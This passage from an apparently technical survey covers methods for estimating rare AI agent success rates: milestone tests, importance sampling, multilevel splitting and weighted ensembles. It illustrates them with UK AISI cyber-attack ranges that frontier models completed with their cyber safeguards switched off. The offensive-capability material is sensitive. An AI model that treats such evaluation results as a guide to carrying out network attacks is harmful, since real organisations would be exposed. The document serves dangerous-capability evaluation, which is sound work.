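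*Imaging-101* (2026) found a similar pattern with a newer model on scientific imaging tasks. It tested Claude Opus 4.6 separately on planning a solution and on writing the necessary modules, and then on the whole task. The model completed 5 of the 7 tasks where it had passed both separate tests. It also completed 3 of the 22 where it had failed both, because it could notice problems and revise its work. The benchmark's percentages imply 17 successes in all, so 12 came on tasks where the model had failed at least one of the separate tests. Multiplying the pass-or-fail results would have predicted failure on all 12. This problem should get worse as agents get better at correcting their own mistakes.

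### Where each stage begins

Even with the milestones enforced, one interval missed the actual success rate. In the agent script task, GPT-3.5-turbo had to modify a program, run it, and modify it again based on the output. It passed the first milestone in only 7 of 100 tests, and all seven solutions appeared poor. Starting from these, it almost never passed the second milestone, so the estimate for the task was 0.1%.

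The researchers then repeated the second milestone starting from a human-written solution, and the estimate rose by a factor of about 40, to 4.3%. These figures imply that the agent passed the second milestone more than half the time when it started from a human's work, and at most about 1% of the time when it started from its own.

It isn't clear which estimate was closer, because the measured rate of 1% came from a single success in 100 runs. If the true rate were 0.3%, the upper limit of the original estimate, there would be a 26% chance of at least one success. If it were 4.3%, there would be a 7% chance of one success or none.

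The original interval was certainly too narrow, because its calculation treats the 100 tests as independent when they began from only seven different states. Suppose that one in five successful searches leaves the booking agent in a good state, from which it pays 60% of the time, and that the rest leave it unable to pay. The true success rate for the payment stage is then 12%. If the evaluator has saved only seven successful searches, there is a 21% chance that none of them led to a good state. In that case, all 100 payment tests fail, and the Bayesian calculation gives an upper limit of 3.6%. More tests from the same seven states would only lower this limit further. The evaluator needs more successful searches, or an interval that allows for differences between starting states.

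A golden solution avoids the shortage of starting states, but it can be better than anything the agent would produce. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had language models keep a running total over many turns and altered the record of the models' earlier answers. The models made more mistakes on later turns when the record contained more errors. A flawless record would therefore make such a model look better at later stages than it is. Models that reason at length before answering were largely unaffected, so this bias may be small for most current agents.

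Liu and Qian (2026), in *Reach or Solve?*, compared starting points made by different agents. They tested two versions of the same small model on household tasks in a text simulation. One version was trained to imitate demonstrations, and the other was trained further by reinforcement learning. Whenever a run was exactly two actions from success, they saved its state and had both versions continue from identical copies. The weaker version finished from 44% of the states it had reached itself and from 59% of those the stronger version had reached. Using the stronger version's states would have raised the estimate of the weaker version's overall success rate from 5.8% to 7.8%. The difference could be due to chance, since the weaker version reached only 16 such states. The stronger version finished from about 95% of the states whichever version had reached them, so starting points may matter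 less when an agent finds the stage easy.

However, flaws in inherited work can greatly reduce a model's success rate. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models on software that another agent had submitted as finished but that still failed some hidden tests. On one of the two benchmarks, the typical starting state already passed 98% of these tests, yet the models' success rates were 21 to 54 percentage points lower than when they started the task from scratch. The models tended to accept the existing work, and in most failed runs the same tests failed at the end as at the start. The study used only flawed starting states and gave the models no record of how the work had been done, so the effect in a milestone test would probably be smaller. But a milestone check can easily miss a flaw of this size, and an evaluator who starts the next stage from a golden solution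 won't see how the flaw affects that stage.

A prepared start can also remove whatever made the agent succeed earlier. Suppose a booking agent correctly understands an ambiguous request in 10% of runs, and passes both the search and the payment in exactly those runs. Its true success rate is 10%. If each stage starts from a golden solution, the agent passes each 10% of the time, and the product is 1%. Saved runs would avoid this error if the saved text includes the correct interpretation, because nearly every continuation would then succeed. They wouldn't help if the shared cause lay outside the saved state, such as a website that works properly only on some days. The general requirement is that success rates from prepared states must be at least as high as those the agent would have in real use, whatever has happened earlier in the run. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport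 assumption and point out that the milestone tests themselves do not check it.

### When the product is too high

Stage tests can also overestimate what an agent will do. In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) divided the analysis of fruit-fly experiments into seven stages. They tested agents on each stage alone and on the whole analysis, with three trials per condition.

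Agents often failed stages in the full analysis that they had passed in isolation. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, passed the last stage, a set of statistical comparisons, in all three trials of that stage alone but in none of the three full runs. When the researchers gave the code from the full runs correct inputs from every earlier stage, it passed in two of the three cases. Bad inputs therefore explain much of the failure, though perhaps not all.

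Bad inputs do not explain the failures at several earlier stages, because the researchers could grade those stages without using the results of previous ones. In the full analysis, the agents wrote simpler programs and trained their models for less time than in the separate tests. They also made basic formatting errors in nearly half of the model files they submitted for two stages, although the instructions were the same. The agents apparently put less effort or attention into each stage when they had seven to do.

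With three trials per condition, the individual rates are very uncertain. The study also doesn't test a complete product, which would be zero because no agent ever passed the first stage, tracking the flies' bodies. It does show that testing one stage in a separate run may not measure the conditional success rate, because the agent has shorter instructions and nothing else to do. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) similarly warns, for pairs of reasoning problems, that a model's success rate on one problem alone may differ from its rate when that problem is part of a longer prompt.

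Evaluators can check for such errors at any stage that some full runs reach. Suppose 40 of 100 full runs reach the payment page and the agent pays in 10 of those, a rate of 25%. If the agent pays in 60% of tests that start from a golden solution, the prepared start is making the stage too easy. This check requires no extra runs if the evaluator has already done the full runs, but it can't be done for late stages that no full run reaches.

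### Suitable tasks and later uses

The method suits tasks with only one practical route. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a DeepMind task in which the agent sets up a Bitcoin wallet. The agent has to download the software, create the wallet and generate an address, and it probably cannot reorder or skip these steps. The researchers expect milestones to give a better estimate for such a task than full runs alone.

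Højmark and colleagues thought most of the tasks in METR's public collection were harder to divide into milestones. One asks the agent to fix several bugs, in any order. Another asks for a website for playing hexagonal chess, which can be built in many ways. Giving the agent a golden solution for the later stages would commit it to somebody else's design. Phuong and colleagues themselves had trouble defining milestones for a computer worm, because the steps depended heavily on the worm's language model. Højmark and colleagues expected the method to become less useful as evaluations grew more complex.

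Asking the agent to submit its progress can also give away part of the solution. If the hard part of a task is working out what to do, a list of milestones makes the task easier. This did not seem to matter in the fruit-fly study. Horstmann and colleagues gave agents either the final goal alone or instructions for every stage, and no agent passed the last stage in either condition. For other tasks, evaluators can check intermediate results without telling the agent which ones they are looking for.

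Starting agents from saved states has become easier since 2024. According to its documentation, UK AISI's evaluation software, Inspect, can save snapshots of an agent's working environment during a run and keep them afterwards. Rebuilding a state by repeating the agent's earlier actions is less reliable. *Lost in Recovery* (2026), a study of agents that operate ordinary computer programs, found that the repeated actions sometimes got out of step with the original run because of timing differences. The researchers tried to rebuild each state up to three times and left out the cases that still failed, which could bias a success rate if those cases were unusually hard.

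Much recent work uses stages for purposes other than estimating a small probability. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), from Google DeepMind, reports separate solve rates for different attack skills, such as 30% for developing malware and 6.25% for exploiting vulnerabilities, and concludes overall that the model lacked the necessary offensive capabilities. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) uses conditional rates to locate failures in security tasks. In most cases where Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed to fail at reusing earlier information, it had never found that information.

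*NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes using milestones to produce training examples. Whenever an attempt passes a milestone, the developers save the workspace and the agent's notes, then continue from there. They train the agent on the completed runs. A final check covers the whole task, including requirements from earlier stages. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether the milestones are the only route or the starting states are typical, because the developers need examples that work and don't need to know how often the agent would have succeeded unaided.

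## Estimating success too rare to observe

When an agent fails every test of one milestone, the milestone method gives an upper limit on the agent's success rate but little idea of the rate itself. Phuong and colleagues had two fallback methods, measuring how much human help the agent needs and calculating how likely the model is to write a known solution. Older engineering methods for rare events sample the most promising attempts more heavily, then correct the estimate for the oversampling. Several research groups applied these methods to language models in 2026.

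### Human help as a measuring device

Expert best-of-N estimates an agent's chance of succeeding alone from the amount of help it needs. Whenever the agent has to act, software samples N possible next messages from the model, removes duplicates and sorts the rest from most to least probable. A human expert reads down the list and picks the first message that looks likely to make progress, and the run continues from there. If that message is at position i, the help counts as log2(i(i + 1)) bits, which is 1 bit at position 1, about 2.6 at position 2 and about 6.8 at position 10. Each bit halves the estimated success rate, so a run that needs b bits in total gives an estimate of 1 in 2^b.

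The formula comes from a probability distribution that gives position i a probability of 1/(i(i + 1)). These probabilities (1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on) sum to 1. The estimate is therefore the chance that positions drawn at random from this distribution would match all of the expert's choices. It would equal the agent's success rate only if any other choice led to failure and the distribution matched how often the agent would send each message.

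This estimate can be far too low when steps are easy. If a task has ten trivial steps, at which any message on the list would work, the expert picks position 1 ten times. Each pick adds one bit, so the estimate is 1/1024 for a task that the agent nearly always completes. The bit count can also be too high for hard steps. If one of 16 equally likely messages is useful and its position in the list is random, the step adds 5.8 bits on average, whereas a 1-in-16 chance corresponds to 4 bits.

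Højmark and colleagues prove that no formula can convert a task's bit count into its success rate. Adding trivial steps to an easy task, such as printing "hello world" at the end, raises its bit count but hardly changes its success rate. With enough of these steps, the easy task has the same bit count as a hard one, so any formula would wrongly give both the same success rate. Counting bits differently at each position might reduce the problem, but the researchers do not expect it to eliminate it.

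They also tried the method on the ten tasks they had used to test milestones, with ten sampled messages per step and three runs per task. All ten estimates were below the rates measured in full runs, by an average of 43 percentage points. The easiest task, in which the agent submits a number and keeps doubling it, got an estimate of 0.004, but the agent completed it in 96% of runs. That task has eight stages, and choosing position 1 at all eight would give an estimate of 1 in 256, or about 0.004. The hardest task, which the same model completed in 1 of 100 runs, got a higher estimate of 0.008.

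### Counting the useful messages

Højmark and colleagues proposed a replacement, the Expert Completion Ratio. The expert reads all ten sampled messages, counts how many would make progress, and continues from the best one. If three of the ten would make progress, the estimated success rate for that step is about 30%. The evaluator then multiplies the rates for all the steps, using the same Bayesian calculation as the milestone method but starting from a Beta(1/50, 1/50) distribution. With this distribution, a step at which all ten messages would make progress gets a mean estimate of 99.8%, compared with 91.7% under the flat distribution. Eight such steps give 98.4%, which was the estimate for the doubling task.

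On the ten tasks, the new estimates differed from the rates in full runs by 8 percentage points on average. The largest error was on the freon problem, where the estimate was 24% and the measured rate was 58%. These measured rates count only runs that passed every milestone in order. Compared with the rates of reaching a correct final answer by any route, the estimates were off by 20 points on average, and eight of the ten were too low.

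The method makes two assumptions that bias the estimate in opposite directions. It treats every message the expert rejects as a certain failure, which makes the estimate too low because an agent may recover from a bad step. It also assumes that later steps would be equally hard after any useful message. The expert always continues from the best message, but an agent working alone would often send one that is merely acceptable, so the later steps may look too easy.

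Neither method can measure a step where the model would send a useful message once in 1,000 tries, because ten samples will almost never include a useful one. An expert would also have to read 2,000 messages for a run of 200 steps, and another expert might judge them differently.

### The probability of a known solution

The last fallback needs no expert during the run. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If evaluators have a golden solution, they can multiply the probabilities the model assigns to the solution's tokens, each given the text and tool outputs before it. The product is the chance that the agent would write exactly that solution, which is a lower bound on the agent's success rate, provided that the solution works whenever the agent writes it.

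The bound is usually too low to be useful. If a solution has 500 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 90%, the product is about 1 in 10^23, although the agent might often succeed with different wording. For a dangerous capability, evaluators mostly want to know how high the success rate could be, which a lower bound does not show.

### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the evaluator draws runs from an altered model (the proposal) that produces the event of interest, such as success at a task, more often than the original model does. The evaluator then weights each run in which the event occurs by the run's probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

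Suppose an agent succeeds once in 10,000 runs and an altered version succeeds once in ten. Suppose also that each successful run is 1,000 times more likely under the altered version. About 50 of 500 altered runs will succeed. Each counts as a thousandth of a success, so the estimate of the original agent's success rate is 0.05/500, or 1 in 10,000. If we ran the original agent 500 times instead, we would have only about a 5% chance of seeing a success.

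The estimate is unbiased if the altered model can produce every successful run that the original can, but it may still be badly wrong. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that the danger is under-coverage, where the altered model neglects some of the ways the event can happen. Suppose the original agent's successes come equally from two routes, and the altered version succeeds by one route in 10% of runs and by the other in one run in a million. In 1,999 out of 2,000 tests of 500 runs each, the neglected route never appears and the estimate is about half the true rate. In the remaining test it appears once, with a weight of 50, and the estimate is 10%, which is 1,000 times too high. The average over all the tests is correct, but an evaluator who runs one test will probably get the low figure and see no sign of a problem.

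Long runs make this harder, because the weight of a run is a product of ratios, one for each token the model writes. (The probabilities of web pages and tool outputs cancel out if the environment responds to both models in the same way.) If the two models' probabilities typically differ by 5% per token, in random directions, then after 10,000 tokens the weights will commonly be about 150 times higher or lower than the median, so a few runs will dominate the estimate.

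### Multilevel splitting

Splitting leaves the agent unchanged and spends more of the budget on runs that are going well. López (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control*, describes a version for simulated wireless networks. For an agent, the steps would be:

1. Choose a score that measures progress, and a series of thresholds, or levels, that lead up to success.
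2. Start a fixed number of runs and continue each until it reaches the first level or fails.
3. Record the share that reached the level, and save the complete state of each of those runs.
4. Draw the same number of starting points at random from the saved states, with repeats, and continue each with fresh randomness towards the next level.
5. Repeat until the last level, which is success, and multiply the shares.

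If there are four levels and a tenth of the runs for each level reach it, the estimated success rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. The variance of the estimate divided by the squared success rate is roughly the sum of (1 − p)/(pM) over the levels, where p is the share of runs that reach a level and M is the number of runs per level. With 1,000 runs per level, this is 4 × 9/1,000 = 0.036, so the standard error is about 19% of the success rate. Direct sampling would need about 280,000 full runs for the same precision.

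The arithmetic is the same as for milestones with saved runs, but a level is a threshold on a score rather than a particular step, so runs can cross it in many ways. The evaluator can also move the levels. If too few runs reach a level, the estimate has high variance, and if none do, the estimate is zero. If nearly all runs reach each level, the evaluator needs many levels to get to a rare event.

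López tested the method on a network that fails if a long delay lasts five seconds. The progress score combined the size of the delay with how long it had lasted. A budget of five million simulation steps allowed only about 4,167 runs of direct sampling. With the same budget, splitting gave estimates of failure probabilities several orders of magnitude below 1 in 4,167.

Subset simulation uses similar levels for problems in which there is no unfinished run to resume. The evaluator draws perhaps 1,000 random inputs, sets a threshold that only the 100 highest-scoring inputs pass, and makes small random changes to those 100, rejecting any change that takes the score below the threshold. Once there are 1,000 inputs above the threshold, the evaluator raises it so that only the best 100 pass, and repeats the process. Each completed level contributes a factor of 0.1 because a tenth of the inputs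 pass its threshold. If 41% of the inputs reach the target after three such levels, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.41, or about 1 in 2,400.

### What keeps the estimate unbiased

Splitting gives the right answer on average only if each continuation is a fair sample of what the agent would have done from that point. The saved state must therefore include everything that affects the rest of the run, such as the conversation, files, open web pages, and the time and messages remaining.

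The evaluator must also draw the states at random from the agent's own runs. Taking states from a golden solution breaks this condition, and so does having an expert always continue from the best of ten messages.

Finally, every run that achieves the outcome has to count as a success, however the agent got there. Estimates that use levels can miss some of these runs. Suppose 10% of runs find a suitable flight by a certain point, and 5% of those go on to complete the booking. The other 90% appear to have made no progress, but 1% of them complete the booking by a route the evaluator did not foresee. The true success rate is 0.5% + 0.9% = 1.4%. If finding the flight is the first level, multiplying the rates gives 0.5%, because splitting drops every run that has not reached that level.

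The weighted ensemble method keeps such runs. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapted it from molecular simulation. In the booking example, 100 runs each start with a weight of 0.01. At the checkpoint, 10 have found a flight and 90 have not. The software draws 50 runs from each group and splits the group's total weight equally among them, so the promising runs have a weight of 0.1/50 = 0.002 each and the others have 0.9/50 = 0.018. The estimate is the total weight of the runs that succeed. A success by the unforeseen route adds 0.018, and the average estimate is 1.4%, which matches the true success rate.

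Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased whatever score the evaluator uses to group the runs. A poor score increases the variance but cannot exclude a valid solution. This removes the main weakness of milestones, as long as the evaluator can save and restore the full state.

### Tests against known probabilities

A method for estimating the probability of rare events is hard to check against direct sampling. For an event with a probability of one in a billion, a reference value with a 10% standard error would require about 100 billion samples. Yang and colleagues avoided this by choosing events whose probabilities they could estimate in another way. In most of their tests, the event was the appearance of a particular token anywhere in a text of up to 50 tokens. Since the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, each sampled text helps estimate the chosen token's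 probability even if that token never appears. This gave reference values with standard errors of around 1% for events as rare as one in a billion.

Their method is importance sampling from a retrained copy of the model, and they tested it on 319 events with two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2. For texts of 50 tokens from GPT-2 Small and events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, it needed about 1,100 samples for 95% of its estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true value, while direct sampling needed about 92 million. Even with retraining included, the new method used about 950 times less computing time. This is the best evidence so far that such methods can work for extremely rare events, although a factor of ten is a wide margin and the events are very simple.

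The savings were much smaller for events with several parts. When three given words had to appear in a fixed order, the largest saving was a factor of 35. It fell to 11 when they could appear in any order, because the altered model had to cover every ordering. An agent task that allows many solutions has the same difficulty on a larger scale. For three-word events with a probability of about 1 in 10,000 or more, direct sampling took less compute because it needed no retraining.

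*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used importance sampling to estimate the probability of an event closer to practical concerns, a model giving an answer that an automatic grader judged harmful. Its estimates matched those from 10,000 direct samples with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. At that probability, however, 10,000 direct samples contain only one harmful answer on average, so the comparison is a rough check for the rarest events. The paper also found that rewording a question could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one prompt may be a poor guide to another.

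In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a tiny model trained on children's stories writes text that is extremely hard to read. They repeatedly cut a story at a random point, had the model rewrite the rest, and favoured versions with more extreme readability scores, then corrected for this preference. Using about 400 million generated tokens, they estimated probabilities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could with the same number. They had no independent reference to check the rarest estimates against, and doubling the length of the procedure changed some of these by nearly their full value. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on events with known probabilities, it was accurate for moderately rare ones but never found any event rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

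Some methods err in a predictable direction. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) applied multilevel splitting to the activations of small models, the numbers a model computes internally before choosing a token. The events they estimated were single tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and one in a billion. They sampled activations from a distribution fitted to the real ones, so the estimates are unbiased only to the extent that the fit is good. An older method that recombines parts of real activations tended to overestimate. When the scoring penalised errors in both directions about equally, splitting was better on two of three models and nearly tied on the third. When it penalised underestimates much more, the older method could score better because of its upward bias. An evaluator seeking an upper limit on a dangerous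 capability might reasonably prefer the older method.

### Finding a score that measures progress

Liu and colleagues show how much the choice of score matters. They used the weighted ensemble to estimate how often a small story-writing model produces a story that a classifier rates as toxic. Over 40 repeats, one version's estimates averaged 1.25 in 100,000, compared with 1.24 in 100,000 from about a million direct samples. The closeness is partly luck. At that rate, a million samples contain only about 13 such stories, so the direct estimate has a standard error of about 28%. The standard deviation of the individual ensemble estimates was also about 1.7 times the rate.

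This version had about half the variance of direct sampling with the same number of samples. It first grouped unfinished stories by the model's activations, then by the classifier's toxicity score once there was enough text to judge. Using the toxicity score throughout gave 2.6 times the variance of direct sampling, and using random groups gave more than five times. The first few words of a story are a poor guide to how toxic it will become, so early decisions based on their toxicity score wasted samples. On a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, the method's errors were between 14% and 26% for three kinds of harmful answer, but these answers had probabilities between 0.25% and 4%, which direct sampling can measure well enough.

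Samples from a weighted ensemble can also be reused if the definition of success changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after collecting their samples, so that milder stories also counted. The versions of the ensemble that used activations stayed within about 3% of the reference. Two other methods had aimed their sampling at the original threshold, and their estimates were about 60% too low at the lowest new one. One was the method of Angell and colleagues, and the other came from *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), which guides unfinished text by what it may become. An evaluator who discovers that a grader has been rejecting valid solutions could regrade the runs from a weighted ensemble without repeating them.

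The problem is simpler when the event itself is a high value of some score. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) used subset simulation to estimate how often a prompt leads to an extremely long or repetitive reply. The progress score was the reply's length or repetitiveness, and the prompts were 40-token sequences generated from random numbers. Each estimate took between 200 and 3,700 replies. The method needed no access to the model's internals, so the researchers could also apply it to commercial models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, they estimated that about 1 in 3,000 such prompts would lead to a reply of at least 20,000 tokens.

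Eshra and colleagues compared four of their estimates with direct sampling, and each time the average of five repeats fell within the 95% interval. They did not check estimates for much rarer events, and they warn that ties can bias the result, for example when many replies have the same length. The estimates also depend heavily on where the prompts come from. For one model, the estimated share of prompts that led to highly repetitive replies fell from 5% to 0.09% when the researchers generated the prompts using a different model's vocabulary. They therefore do not present their figures as rates that users would see.

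### Long agent tasks

None of these studies estimated how often an agent completes a long task. Yang and colleagues tested texts of at most 50 tokens, and Dorman and colleagues tested texts of at most 100. The 20,000-token replies were longer, but each was a single answer, and the researchers varied the prompt instead of following the choices an agent makes during a task.

One obstacle is the lack of a natural progress score. Yang and colleagues point out that many agent events, such as deleting important data, either happen or don't. The ideal score would be the probability that the event will eventually happen, given the run so far, but at the start of the run that is the number the evaluator is trying to estimate. Yang and colleagues suggest using a necessary condition as a guide. For a booking agent, this might be reaching the payment page, which every successful run must do but which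 does not guarantee success. Because files and web pages often show how far an agent has got, such a score may work better for agents than the early words of a story did for toxicity, but nobody has tested this yet.

Another obstacle is restoring the environment's state. Evaluation software can save and restore a simulated computer, but it can't reset a live website or unsend an email. Splitting is therefore most practical for tasks that run entirely in a controlled environment.

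Cost would limit the precision. For the machine-learning task that cost $400 per attempt, four levels with 100 runs each would cost at most $160,000, compared with $4 million for 10,000 full attempts. If a tenth of the runs reached each level, the standard error would be about 60% of the success rate. This figure understates the error, because the formula ignores the ancestry that runs share. With ten runs reaching each level, the final successes would typically descend from only about four of the ten that reached the first level, even if all ten were equally good starting points. Repeating the whole procedure several times independently and measuring how much the estimates vary would give a more realistic margin of error, but each repeat would cost as much as the first.

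Evaluators could first test splitting on a short, cheap agent task with a success rate near 1 in 1,000. At five cents a run, 100,000 direct runs would cost $5,000 and measure that rate to within about 10%, which is precise enough to check the estimate from splitting.

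## How well partial progress predicts a finished task

Splitting depends on a score for how far a run has progressed through a task. Many evaluators already publish such scores as results, but there is no general rule for converting a score into the probability that the run will complete the task.

### Ways to score an unfinished run

Suppose a booking has four stages: choosing a flight, entering the traveller's details, paying, and checking the confirmation. An agent picks a flight that is over budget, enters the details correctly, and gets stuck on the payment page. The agent scores 50% if the evaluator counts every stage it got past (two of four), but 25% if the evaluator counts only the stages it completed correctly (one of four).

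These scores give each stage equal weight. The evaluator could instead weight the stages by how long they take a person, perhaps 20 minutes for choosing the flight, five for the details, four for paying and one for the confirmation. The same run then scores 83% for the stages it got past or 17% for the one it did correctly, and none of the four scores is wrong.

Partial credit can also come entirely from the easier stages. ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, gives agents 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It records how far they get, from triggering the flaw to running any code they like on the target. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, gives the Chinese model Kimi K3 a score of 32%, although it never reached the last stage.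 The strongest models reached that stage for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

### The Last Ones

Evaluators first tested hacking skills with capture-the-flag puzzles, where the agent breaks into a server to find a hidden piece of text. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that these puzzles are easy to grade but show only whether the agent solved them, so UK AISI began to add checkpoints. It also began to build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of many machines. On a range, an agent may have to back out of dead ends, or use a document from one part of the network to attack another part.

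One of these ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, starting after the attacker has got in. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. No model finished the attack, and the best single run completed 22 steps.

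Those 22 steps are 69% of the total, but they account for only about 6 of the 14 hours the institute estimated a human expert would need, or 43%. They would take the expert about 16 minutes each on average, compared with about 48 minutes for each of the other ten. In later publications, the institute estimates 20 hours for the whole range. By that estimate, the best run completed between 30% and 60% of the work measured in expert time, depending on how the extra six hours are divided between the last ten steps and the first 22.

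The first full completions came in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 of 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview and 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gave an earlier count of 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. Such small differences mean little with ten runs. At 95% confidence, three successes are compatible with a true rate of 7% to 65%, and six with 26% to 88%. By that summer, the strongest models had finished in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts, and Kimi K3 had finished in one.

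### What the step counts forewarned

Until April 2026, no model had finished the task, so only the step counts showed that models were improving. However, the step counts poorly predicted when a model would first finish. The 10-million-token average had risen by about eight steps in 18 months, and at that pace it would have taken another four years to reach 32, but the first completion came two months later.

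That comparison somewhat understates how well the step counts predicted completion. The completed runs had a budget of 100 million tokens, and Opus 4.6 already averaged 16 steps with that budget. As agents improve, their best runs will also finish the task long before their average run does. The best run of 22 steps was therefore a better warning than the average of 9.8, although a maximum depends on how many runs the evaluator does.

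Late progress looks sudden because small gains per step multiply over a long chain. An agent that passes each of 32 independent steps about 96.3% of the time will finish all of them 30% of the time. If it passes each step about 98.4% of the time, it will finish 60% of the time. Few tests of single steps would detect that difference of two percentage points.

We can use the same model to convert an average step count into a completion rate. If every step succeeds with probability q and a run ends at its first failure, the average number of steps completed is q(1 − q³²)/(1 − q). An evaluator can solve for q using the observed average, then calculate q³², the chance of finishing all 32 steps. The table compares the results with the actual completions at 100 million tokens.

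| Model | Average steps (of 32) | Completion rate if all steps are equally hard | Actual completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 22% | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 25% | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 22 | 46% | 3 of 10 |
| Strongest US models (July) | 28.5 | 80% | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

The calculated rate is too high in every row. Any one of these gaps could be due to chance, but together they suggest that the later steps are harder, which fits the estimates of human time. Runs can also end because the budget is used up, which the model doesn't include. An evaluator could correct for both once some agents had finished the range, but by then it would be too late to warn of the first success.

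Agents with the same average number of steps can also have different completion rates. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of its ten runs and averaged about 18 in the other seven, for an overall average of about 22. An agent that stopped at step 22 in every run would have the same average but a completion rate of zero.

Earlier scores gave even less warning of success on the institute's second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The best models up to February 2026 averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run got past three. Mythos Preview failed to complete the attack in April, but the newer version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts in May. AISI noted that the April model got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so its failure didn't necessarily mean it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. When steps come in a fixed order,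 an agent that gets stuck scores zero on all the later ones, including any it could have done.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, was about as good as Opus 4.6 at tasks testing single skills. On The Last Ones, it used slightly fewer tokens than any other model to reach step 7. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled and finished about level with the older Opus 4.5. AISI says step counts alone cannot show whether such a model lacks a particular hacking skill or cannot keep a long plan going. Starting GLM-5.2 just after step 11, as in the milestone method, would help separate the two explanations.

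### A range that fell all at once

In the latest results, two models finished the task in every completed run, which leaves little partial progress to measure for them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in 12 of 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11 completed runs, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none. All three had their cyber safeguards switched off. AISI had spent five months building the range, and its chief executive wrote that they had expected it "to hold for a lot longer."

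Tests of separate skills gave some indication that the newer model would improve, but not of how much. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, from the security company Irregular, reports that the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved all 22 of the company's medium and hard single-skill challenges at least once. It solved only 7 of 11 long scenarios and 19 of 197 challenges in the company's FrontierCyber suite. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by itself.

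Succeeding at least once is a generous standard for a skill that an agent has to use at the right moment in a long attack. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives average success rates instead. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, these rose from 94% to 100% for simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but hardly changed for evading detection (51% and 52%). Although these improvements are moderate, the success rate on Zero Energy rose from 0% to 100%.

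A range without a planted route also has no obvious list of steps to count. Evaluators can still give credit for general achievements, such as taking control of a first machine, but different attacks may reach these in different orders or skip some. Partial scores may therefore be harder to define as tests become more realistic.

### When most of the work is done

Two cyber ranges are a small sample, but *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 1,050 tasks (5,250 runs) in seven simulated business settings, including finance, logistics and manufacturing. Each task has many parts, and later parts use the results of earlier ones. A rule-based program first completed every task, which confirmed that the tasks were possible. Task size, measured by the amount of text in the program's commands and their results, ranged from about 64,000 tokens to about a million.

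The study grades the final state of each run in two ways. Local-goal completion is the number of goals the agent has met divided by the number in the whole task, including stages it never reached. Task success requires meeting every local goal and some conditions that apply to the whole task. In the logistics tasks, for example, each accepted passenger booking is a local goal, but the agent must also deliver the cargo to succeed.

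A high partial score was weaker evidence of a finished task when the task was large. Among runs that met at least 80% of their local goals, the share that succeeded fell from 92.1% on the smallest tasks to 65.7% on the largest. With a threshold of 90%, it fell from 95.3% to 71.6%. Average local-goal completion also fell, from 90.4% to 46.8%, and the average success rate fell from about 76% to 22%.

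Part of this decline is arithmetic, because a run fails if it misses even one goal, and larger tasks offer more ways to fall just short. An agent that scores 80% or more can have missed at most one goal on a task with five, but up to 20 on a task with 100. The percentages also describe runs that had already ended, so they are not forecasts for a run that is 80% complete and still going.

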